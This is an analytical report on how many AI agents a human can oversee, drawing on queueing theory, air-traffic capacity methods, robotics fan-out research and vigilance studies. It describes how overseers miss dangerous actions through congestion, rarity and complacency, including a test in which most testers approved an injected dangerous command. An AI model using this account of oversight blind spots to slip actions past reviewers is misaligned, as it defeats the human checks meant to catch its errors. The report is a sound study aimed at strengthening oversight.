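A general rule called Little's law says that the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays, so L = λT. Substituting this gives T = (λT + 1)/μ, and solving for T gives

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

The delay depends on the gap between the rate at which cases arrive and the rate at which the reviewer can finish them, so it rises steeply near full utilisation. The table shows the delay for a reviewer who averages five minutes per case, or 12 cases an hour.

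| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Mean time from arrival to decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | 70% | 17 minutes | 2.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 23 |

Going from 8.4 to 11 cases an hour adds less than a third to the work but more than triples the wait. At the lower rate, the wait stays at 17 minutes because the reviewer is free for 30% of the hour, though a manager may see that free time as room for more agents.

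Review times for agents' work probably vary more than this model allows, which lengthens the queue further. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before review begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. For the exponential distribution c is 1, so the middle term is also 1 and the formula gives the same wait as the simple model. For the earlier mix of 95 one-minute cases and five 40-minute cases, c² is about 8.3, so the mean wait is almost five times what the simple model predicts for the same average review time. At 70% utilisation the mean wait is 32 minutes, although most cases take only one minute to review.

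Bartolucci and Vivo model the queue of tasks facing a team that uses AI to draft work. In their example, a task takes one hour by hand, or half an hour of review with AI, but 15% of AI drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes more than two hours to repair later. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the times vary much more. If a task arrives every two hours, the mean wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. The time saved outweighs the extra variation only if the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time when working by hand. The numbers are illustrative, so the example shows that AI can lengthen a queue while saving labour, but not how often it does.

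The simple model assumes that cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate, while agents that run overnight may deliver their results all at once. It also assumes an unlimited pool of cases, but an agent that has paused for an answer sends nothing more until it gets one, so the queue can't grow forever. Several reviewers sharing one queue also do better than the formula suggests, because a case waits only when all of them are busy.

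The formula's least realistic assumption is that a person at 95% utilisation in the eighth hour works as fast and as accurately as a person at 50% in the first. A tired reviewer may slow down, which lowers μ and lengthens the queue, or may keep up the pace and miss more. Measures of waiting time don't capture the second failure. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns against software that assigns cases without accounting for the reviewer's fatigue.

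Reviewers may also check less for a perfectly rational reason. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so time costs more when the queue is long. In a second model, Bartolucci and Vivo suppose that a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and examines it only if that probability exceeds

π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of delaying the other cases, K is the loss from an error that gets through, and κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. Congestion raises θ and therefore the threshold. In their example, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer waves through drafts with a one-in-four chance of error at the very time when such drafts have become more common.

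*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a firm that pushed its developers to produce much more with AI. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the queue for substantive review never regained its earlier speed. But the firm also began to approve some changes automatically, so the fall reflects a decision by management as well as pressure on reviewers. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped reviewing carefully.

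### How air traffic control sets a limit

Other professions set limits on this kind of work. United States law, for example, caps the number of cytology slides one person may screen in a day. Air traffic control has the most fully developed method for setting a limit, because it derives a number from the tasks people do, and planners enforce that number.

Air traffic controllers are each responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. A sector's capacity is the number of flights that can enter it in an hour without overloading its controllers. Eurocontrol, the European air navigation safety organisation, estimates capacity with a method called CAPAN, which *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) describes in detail. Analysts feed a day of real flight plans into a simulator. Each event, such as a flight entering the sector or two aircraft on crossing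 paths, triggers tasks for a controller, and each task has a duration in seconds that operational experts have agreed on. The simulator adds up the task time in every hour. Analysts run the day several times with random changes to entry times and aircraft performance, average the results and find the busiest hour. They then add or remove flights until tasks fill 70% of that hour, or 42 minutes. The number of flights at that point is the sector's capacity.

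Flynn and colleagues also give a simplified formula, with a standard number of seconds for each kind of work:

workload = 43 × flights + 70 × crossing conflicts + 10 × other conflicts + 15 × climbs and descents

Suppose 40 flights enter in an hour, with five crossing conflicts, six other conflicts and 20 climbs or descents. The controller has 2,430 seconds of work, or about 40 minutes, which is just under the limit. With ten crossing conflicts, the same 40 flights create 46 minutes of work and overload the sector. The controller's workload therefore depends on more than the number of flights, just as an overseer's workload depends on more than the number of approval prompts.

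Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* reserves the remaining 30% for recuperation and for work that the simulator cannot tie to a particular event, such as scanning the radar screen, so it is not spare time. CAPAN's 70% therefore has a different basis from the 70% in the queueing table, which leaves enough slack to keep waits short.

Eurocontrol chose the 70% threshold empirically, not from a theory of attention. Russo reports that it did so during the first CAPAN studies, by adjusting the simulator's task logic and comparing it with real-time simulations, in which controllers handle simulated traffic. Flynn and colleagues report that an operational trial also supported the threshold. At least two working controllers from each unit still help to check the tasks and flight paths in every study.

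The threshold thus applies only to CAPAN's own list of tasks, and other countries use different numbers. *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, a presentation by the International Civil Aviation Organization, says there is no universal rule. One American method sets the threshold at 90% of a 15-minute period. Brazil assumes that controllers can spend 40% to 60% of their time planning how to keep aircraft apart, depending on whether they have surveillance equipment such as radar. A method that times more of the work can allow a higher percentage, so these figures don't show that American controllers work harder.

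Estimates for the same airspace can differ widely too. For one sector run from Maastricht, a curve fitted to the whole day's traffic gave a capacity of 49 flights an hour, and the busiest-hour method gave 42. The air traffic service had declared a capacity of 33. Flynn and colleagues found that the fitted curve usually gave too high an estimate, because easy hours count as much as difficult ones in the fit. They proposed fitting it only to the harder situations, arguing that people responsible for safety should plan pessimistically.

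When planners expect traffic to exceed the declared figure, they restrict how many flights enter, typically by holding aircraft on the ground. Flynn and colleagues estimate that air traffic delays cost airlines between €1.3 billion and €1.9 billion a year. The alternative is to split the sector between more controllers. In January 2025, the control centre in Jacksonville, Florida, divided one busy sector at about 37,000 feet. This nearly doubled capacity, from 21 aircraft in a peak 15-minute period to 20 in one new sector and 21 in the other. But each new sector needs its own staffed position and radio frequency, and controllers have to coordinate flights that cross between sectors.

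### What a limit for AI overseers would need

An organisation could copy much of this method by listing what its overseers do, from reading a plan to investigating a strange log entry, and timing each task. ICAO's presentation reports advice to observe each kind of task at least 25 times during peak traffic, with as many different controllers as possible, so that a few very quick or slow ones do not distort the average. Overseers' tasks probably vary more than radio calls do, so the organisation would need to observe each kind more times.

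Predicting how long an item will take to check, before anyone opens it, would also help. Naito proposes a score built from things a computer can count, such as the number of claims in a patent application. The score is the product of each count divided by its median in past submissions, with any ratio below 1 raised to 1. A code change with twice the median number of lines and three times the median number of files would score 6 if both features had equal weight. Comparing such scores with reviewers' recorded times would show whether they predict review time. No one has yet validated such a score, though a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications found that those with more claims took longer to examine.

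The hardest thing to establish is how much work is too much. When an air traffic controller has too many aircraft, the controller and any observer can usually tell within minutes. An overloaded reviewer of AI output may feel fine and approve a bad item that causes no trouble for months. Aviation validates its limits in large part by asking experienced people whether the load seems manageable, but reviewers' answers to that question would be weaker evidence. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that research on human oversight of AI consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, so it offers little to draw on.

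The Harvard JOLT Digest, a law and technology publication, points out that the EU AI Act and a Californian proposal for critical infrastructure both require human oversight but don't define the capacity it takes.

Naito proposes the most specific limit. For each type of task, an institution would plot error rates against daily workload, counting missed defects, wrong approvals and decisions later reversed. It would then cap reviewers' hours safely below the point where errors begin to rise, and occasionally plant known errors to check that the cap still works. The cap applies to the time reviewers actually spend, so it protects them even when an item takes much longer than expected, and unfinished work waits until the next period.

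When a team caps its weekly review hours, excess work causes visible delays instead of hidden errors. If a team with a cap of 100 hours a week receives 120 hours of work, its backlog grows by 20 hours every week, and after ten weeks a new item waits two weeks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when load exceeds a set threshold, so that the backlog stops growing.

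Until an organisation has its own error data, it could use CAPAN's 70% figure. The 100 agents in the earlier example, which create six hours of checking every hour, would then need nine overseers instead of six. The 70% is only a planning allowance, since it comes from work with radar screens and radio calls.

Better data might not reveal an obvious place to set the limit. Naito's procedure works best if errors stay flat up to some workload and then start to climb. The inspection studies suggest that errors rise gradually with speed. If they also rise gradually with workload, starting from the first hour, any workload will cause some extra mistakes, and the organisation has to decide how many it will accept.

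## How many agents one person can supervise

A manager who knows how long each check takes must still decide how many agents to assign to each overseer. Robotics researchers worked on the same problem in the early 2000s and developed a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one operator can direct at once.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. The robot works acceptably without attention for a while, called the neglect time (NT). A person then needs some time to put it back on course, called the interaction time (IT). A full cycle lasts NT + IT and keeps the person busy for IT of it, so the robot takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. Fan-out is one divided by that share:

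FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If an AI agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, it takes up a sixth of the overseer's time, and fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. With perfect timing, five agents would be running at any moment while the overseer dealt with the sixth.

Measuring neglect time requires a standard for acceptable work. For a robot that has to reach a target, this could be a minimum speed of progress, with neglect time ending when the robot falls below it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random points with random goals and timed how long they kept going alone. The results were consistently too high, because people using the robots redirected them as soon as they saw them heading for a dead end. People also gave the robots short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood then timed real use instead,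 from one command until the robot either stopped making progress or received another command.

Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is thinking. The person has to notice which robot needs help, recall what it was doing and work out a solution before giving any command. Olsen and Wood therefore estimated it indirectly, by giving people more robots than they could use, counting how many were moving on average, and dividing the average running time by that count. This calculation assumes the formula is correct, so they tested the formula by changing the robots while keeping the controls the same. If the formula holds, the estimated interaction time should not change.

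In each test, eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. The simplest robot stopped at any obstacle, a better one bounced off and continued, and the best planned a path around whatever it could sense nearby. The table shows the average number of robots each person kept moving.

| Robot | Obstacle density 35% | Obstacle density 22% |
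|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The estimated interaction time did not differ significantly between the three robots at either density, which supports the formula. The formula did worse when people could barely keep one robot going, because they spent their time steering and planned little. Interaction time also seems to rise with the number of robots, since people have more to monitor and remember. When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the estimated interaction time fell by more than a quarter. An organisation that measures interaction time with two agents per overseer would therefore overestimate how many agents each overseer can handle.

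Motivation mattered too. In earlier trials without prizes, some participants kept far fewer robots busy than they easily could have. The figures in the table come from motivated participants in short races.

The formula is still in use. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality system for supervising drones, used it to choose the size of each fleet. Each drone needed the operator's attention about every 263 seconds. Half of the interactions were launches after charging, which took about 5 seconds each. The rest were manual rescues, which took about 38 seconds, or route changes, which took about 51. Those times imply a fan-out of between nine and twelve.

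All of this assumes that the robots are alike and independent. Differences are easy to accommodate by adding up the share of the overseer's time that each robot needs, up to a total of 100%. For example, a robot that needs half of the overseer's time leaves room for three that need a sixth each. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect times to work out which teams of robots one person could manage.

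Agents are harder to supervise when their tasks depend on each other. One developer told Long and colleagues that when agents did overlapping work on the same program, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another. Eleven of the 14 developers divided their code or tasks so that agents would not change each other's output.

Links between agents can also save attention. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that an operator who sends one command to many robots spends less time on each. A developer gets the same benefit by adding a rule to an instruction file that every agent reads. But in experiments reported in Perkins's *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), group commands made it harder for operators to observe and direct individual robots.

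### Time spent waiting for the overseer

The formula also assumes that the overseer turns to each agent the moment it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this by adding the time each vehicle spends waiting (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the agent in the earlier example waits 4 minutes before the overseer gets to it, fan-out falls from 6 to 20/(4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5.

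An agent may wait because the overseer is busy with another one, or because the overseer has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed the problem. Overload can cause this loss of awareness, and so can boredom when little is happening.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to each supervise four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned routes to their targets on their own, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Each person used one of four displays, with three people per display. The simplest display showed a table of times. The second showed a visual timeline, and the third added advice on how to avoid busy periods. With the fourth, software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within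 30 seconds.

Operators took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a problem once they turned to it. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds. A problem counted as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing else, for example when an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling.

Adding the waits to the formula lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67% in the busier session, depending on the display. The drop was 36% even when operators only had to step in for exceptions, because they still failed to notice some drones whose plans needed changing. The advice on busy periods backfired because operators became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule and neglected drones that needed immediate help.

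These percentages describe changes in a prediction. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment did not test whether performance broke down at the predicted number. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are also uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected formula as an upper limit, not an exact forecast.

It is debatable whether both waits belong in the denominator. While one agent waits in a queue, the overseer is doing useful work on another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. But the overseer could have used the time lost to an unnoticed problem. An organisation that doesn't mind its agents queueing can therefore run more of them than the corrected formula allows. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found in simulations that the largest manageable team always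 equalled or exceeded the original fan-out figure. The size depended on how much neglect and interaction times varied and on the order in which the operator helped the robots. This suggests that queues are less serious, but better scheduling doesn't reduce the time lost to unnoticed problems.

Waits also depend on how many agents are running. If the 4-minute wait in the example came from running six agents, it would probably be shorter with three, and the overseer might then manage four. An organisation would have to keep changing the number of agents and measuring the waits until the formula gives the number it is running.

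### How long people leave an agent alone

Neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine, as Olsen and Wood found when their users stepped in early. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits it into the time a robot can run by itself and the time a person estimates it can. The robot's actual ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between ability and estimate widens. In the paper's experiment, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, and the new model predicted it more accurately. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a second test setting.

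The older formulas already show that a wrong estimate in either direction wastes capacity. Suppose an agent can work for 20 minutes before going wrong, but the overseer expects only 8 and so spends 4 minutes on it after every 8 minutes of work. Fan-out drops from 6 to 3. If the overseer instead expects 40 minutes, the agent is stuck for the last 20, and the corrected formula gives a fan-out of 20/(4 + 20) + 1, or about 1.8.

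Making an agent more capable does little to increase the number of agents one person can supervise until that person learns how far to trust it. They may have to learn this again whenever a new model replaces the old one. In work where faults surface weeks later, there may not be enough time to learn it before the next replacement.

### What the robotaxi ratio shows

Driverless taxis seem to far exceed these numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. But these staff answer requests for information from the cars rather than watching them, and the car's software may reject their advice.

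The ratio limits how much attention the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time, so each ride gets at most 1.8 minutes of staff time on average. The true figure is lower if staff spend part of their shifts waiting for requests, as they must to answer quickly.

How much lower is unknown, because Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an inquiry that asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, for this figure. All seven refused to provide it. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a fan-out without knowing how often cars request help and how long each request takes. The fleet figure doesn't help much either, since some of the 3,000 vehicles are presumably parked or charging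 at any given moment.

Markey's report is openly critical of the industry, but it relies largely on the companies' own answers. It found no federal standards for remote assistance. Average one-way delays between car and operator ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and some companies gave no figure. About half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas and need only a local driving licence.

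The ratio also covers only the difficulties the car's software detects. If the software makes an error without detecting a problem, it doesn't request help, and no remote worker sees the error. Remote workers can also make mistakes. The report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo had said its software could reject such advice.

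Robotaxis also have the advantage that several companies design them to pull over if an operator doesn't respond in time. A coding agent can similarly pause safely before its first change to a database, but stopping halfway through the change may leave the database unusable.

### Parallel coding sessions

For AI agents that write software, most published numbers are anecdotes. In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani reports a personal ceiling of three to four sessions at once and relays the programmer Simon Willison's remark that running four agents leaves him worn out by 11 in the morning. Osmani finds that the kind of work matters more than the number of agents, so two agents on new design problems are more tiring than four on routine conversions of old code. He produces more code with six sessions, but more of it is good enough to merge without another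 look when he runs three.

The interviews by Long and colleagues are more systematic, though they still rely on self-reports. Interviewees typically ran three sessions at once. The most each had run ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had given small, isolated problems to 20 cloud sessions. They usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first, and this wait is the idle time in the fan-out formula.

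Long and colleagues also measured this number when they tested their dashboard, by counting the agents each developer used on six small programming jobs. The peak number of agents in use at once averaged 2.3 with the developers' usual tools and 3.3 with the dashboard and its planning tool. Eight of the 16 developers finished all six jobs with their usual tools, and 14 did with the dashboard and planning tool. Six jobs of this size last only about a quarter of an hour, so some developers may have run out of work to hand out before they reached the limit of their attention. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation, and it makes measured fan-out too low.

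*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that had the company's coding agent, Codex, write all of its software. Three engineers merged about 1,500 sets of changes in five months, and the bottleneck became people's capacity to test the product. Lopopolo calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource". The team gave the agents tools for testing their own work, passed almost all review to other agents and stopped requiring a person to approve changes. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, it is better to fix mistakes later than to wait, but that this would be irresponsible where output is low.

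Two months later, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, wrote that most engineers could comfortably manage three to five sessions. With more, engineers forgot which session was doing what and became less productive. They wrote, "The agents were fast, but we had a system bottleneck: human attention." To address this, they built Symphony, which assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and restarts any agent that stalls. Engineers review the results instead of steering sessions.

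Some teams using Symphony merged six times as many changes in the first three weeks. But they could no longer correct an agent midway, and some results missed the goal completely. For ambiguous problems, the engineers went back to working with agents directly. OpenAI sells Codex and benefits from impressive numbers, and a count of merged changes doesn't measure how many faults got through. Symphony shows that one person can start many more than three to five agents, but it doesn't establish that one person can oversee that many.

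These reports cluster at three to five sessions even though a single run can last for hours. Lopopolo mentions Codex working on one task for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. If an agent needed only 4 minutes of attention after a six-hour run, fan-out would be 91. The number of sessions probably stays low because six hours of work takes much longer to check than 20 minutes of work. If neglect time and interaction time both grow eighteenfold, fan-out remains 6, so longer runs raise fan-out only if interaction time grows more slowly than neglect time.

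### Does human effort grow with the task?

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a law about a similar limit in computing. Suppose a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, while N processors can share the rest. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/N of its original time, so the speedup is

S(N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. If a person has to do 10% of a job, 10 agents make it 5.3 times as fast, 100 agents make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast. Fan-out has the same limit. The agent in the example needs a person for 4 minutes in every 24, so s is one-sixth and the limit is 6.

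*The Novelty Bottleneck*, by Jacky Liang, extends this reasoning to tasks of different sizes. A task consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants. The person has to specify those. Each decision also brings an average amount of checking (c_v), correcting (c_c) and dividing up of the work (c_d), so total human effort is

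H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Better agents reduce the terms in brackets, but unless all of them reach zero, a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. Liang predicts that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stops growing.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a person has to check its work every 22 steps to keep an 80% chance that all the steps since the last check are correct. A task of 10,000 steps then needs about 450 checks. At 99.9% reliability, the person can check every 223 steps, and the same task needs about 45 checks. In both cases, doubling the length of the task doubles the number of checks. The formula in Liang's paper gives a tenfold reduction in checks for each tenfold drop in errors, although Liang describes the reduction as merely logarithmic.

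Liang also simulated the model. When 30% of decisions were novel, a much more capable agent cut human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36, and effort grew in proportion to task size with either agent. The simulation can't confirm the model because it follows the model's own rules, and Liang acknowledges that the linear growth comes from the assumptions. Specifying novel decisions accounts for 0.30 of the 0.36 units. Checking accounts for only 0.02, a value Liang chose rather than measured, so the simulation is not much help in estimating how much oversight a better agent needs.

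Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. For example, it treats decisions as separate, but one early choice can settle thousands of later ones. Lopopolo's team turned its preferences about code into automatic rules, each written once and then applied to every line the agents wrote. Liang accepts that this kind of hierarchy among decisions could produce slower growth than the model predicts.

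The model also assumes that people have to inspect a fixed share of the output. Automated tests and proof checkers can examine any amount of work without a person reading it, although someone still has to make sure they test for the right thing. An overseer who only wants to estimate the error rate also has little more to read as output grows, because a random sample of a few hundred results is almost as informative about a million results as about ten thousand.

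Liang thinks that if the model fails, the most likely reason is that agents learn from the answers people give them. The share of novel decisions would then fall as a task went on. Suppose the chance that a decision needs a person is 1 for the first decision, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions would need a person about 7.5 times on average, and a task of 2,000 only about 8.2 times. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no system had shown this kind of learning within a task. Written rules and saved notes let agents keep some of what they learn from one task to the next.

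Other factors increase the effort required. The model assumes that people know what they want at the start, but they often find out only when they see a result. Liang gives the example of asking an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The user may realize that this instruction is incomplete only when the agent proposes something legally doubtful, or a business that would collapse after six months. Larger projects create more occasions for such discoveries.

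The evidence Liang cites is inconclusive. It includes a trial by METR in which experienced developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. That result fits the model, but the trial compared work with and without AI rather than small and large tasks. A direct test would give people and their agents tasks of increasing size, plant faults in them, and measure how much human time it takes to catch the same share of faults at each size.

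Even if the number of decisions overseers must make grows in strict proportion to the work agents do, overseers' own work need not increase, because the effort per decision may fall faster than the number of decisions rises. For example, if agents do five times as much work but each decision needs only a tenth of the attention, overseers' work falls by half.

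## How accuracy falls with repetition, rarity and trust

People catch a smaller share of faults when the work goes on for a long time, when faults are rare, and when the machine they are checking is nearly always right. Calculations of review capacity and fan-out usually treat that share as constant throughout the day. Most of the evidence comes from radar operators, radiologists and people in simulated cockpits, but experiments published in 2026 tested people supervising coding agents.

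### Ability and readiness to object

A reviewer who starts to miss more bad items may have become worse at telling them from good ones, or may only have become more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Bad items give a stronger impression on average, though some good items look worse than some bad ones. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a certain level, called the criterion.

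Psychologists call the reviewer's ability sensitivity and write it d′. It is the distance between the average impression from bad items and the average from good ones, in standard deviations. They calculate it from the catch rate H and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of good items that the reviewer flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The criterion is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. It is 0 for a reviewer who has no bias toward approving or objecting, and it rises as the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object. The table shows a reviewer who starts well and three ways the catch rate could fall.

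| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| More reluctant to object | 59% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Less able to tell good from bad | 59% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Looks at only half the items | 45% | 5% | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The drop in the catch rate to 59% does not alone show whether reviewers became more reluctant to object or less able to spot problems. For this reason, *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research for relying on detection rates alone. The difference matters to a manager because a reluctant reviewer can recover by objecting more readily, while a reviewer who has lost ability can catch more that way only by raising many more false alarms.

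Researchers can easily misread the last row. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, point out that a person who looks away for part of a watch makes fewer catches and fewer false alarms. The formulas then give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, even though the person judges as well as ever when looking.

### Long watches

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock hand for more than two hours and report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not sustain their attention without making mistakes. After the first half hour, participants reliably detected fewer of the double steps, a decline now known as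 the vigilance decrement.

Psychologists have disagreed about why people detect fewer targets as a long watch goes on. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, meaning that people need more evidence before they report a target. Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock test, found a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other signals. Raja Parasuraman later proposed that both happen, but under different conditions. In one of his experiments, people listened for a target among sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Their criterion became stricter in every condition, but their sensitivity fell only when the sounds came at the faster rate and they had to compare each one with a standard they remembered.

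A meta-analysis by See and colleagues in 1995 then found losses of sensitivity much more widely. The average effect size across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies was 0.71, which is fairly large. Klein and Feltmate describe newer challenges to that conclusion. False alarms are so rare in many of these experiments that researchers can't estimate sensitivity well, and some participants may have stopped looking.

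These findings apply best to an overseer who watches an agent live, because a worrying step may scroll past in seconds. Broadbent concluded in a later book that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. An approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, so if people get worse at answering prompts, the classic vigilance decrement is probably not the main cause.

### Rare faults

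People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal flow of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. In a later session, six radiologists read just these 100 cases, half of which had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since the radiologists presumably knew that the later session was for research.

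People also miss a larger share of targets in laboratory search tasks when the targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

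Signal detection theory predicts some of this even for a perfectly rational reviewer. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should object only when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one:

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

where p is the share of items that are bad. Suppose both mistakes cost the same and the reviewer has the sensitivity of 2.6 in the table's first row. If half the items are bad, β is 1 and the reviewer catches 90% of them. If 1% are bad, β is 99 and the same reviewer, with the same ability, should catch only about 30%.

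But the mistakes are rarely equally bad. If missing a command that deletes a customer database is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, β returns to 1 and the reviewer should again catch 90%. The mammography result suggests that people respond to rarity even when a miss can cause serious harm. Habit may contribute too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes observers who get so used to responding "absent" that they do it too early, and reviewers who repeatedly click "approve" may do the same.

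As agents improve, a human check removes a smaller share of the remaining faults, but this does not make reliable agents more dangerous than unreliable ones. In the baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets per thousand bags fell by a factor of 12.5.

### Trust in reliable automation

The cockpit experiments tested how well people notice failures when a machine does the checking. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software watched four gauges for malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had sixteen malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any that the software missed.

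The software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants, 9 in every block for others, and alternated between the two rates for the rest. From the second block on, people with the alternating software detected significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with consistent software stayed low. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the software off, and the people who had used the consistent version improved but still detected fewer faults than the others.

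Researchers call this failure to look for errors complacency. It is closely related to automation bias, which is accepting a wrong answer that is in plain view. People whose software always caught 9 malfunctions did no better than those whose software always caught 14, which suggests that the software's consistency mattered more than its quality. But the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

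Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people, in which the gap opened after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. Complacency therefore looks like a decision about where to direct attention. In the 1992 experiment, participants were partly following instructions, because the researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel. A developer who answers one agent's prompts while reviewing another's code faces similar pressure, usually with a deadline as well.

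### One dangerous command among the prompts

Claude Code originally asked people to approve commands one at a time. In its newer auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) checks them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

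The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier let through. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

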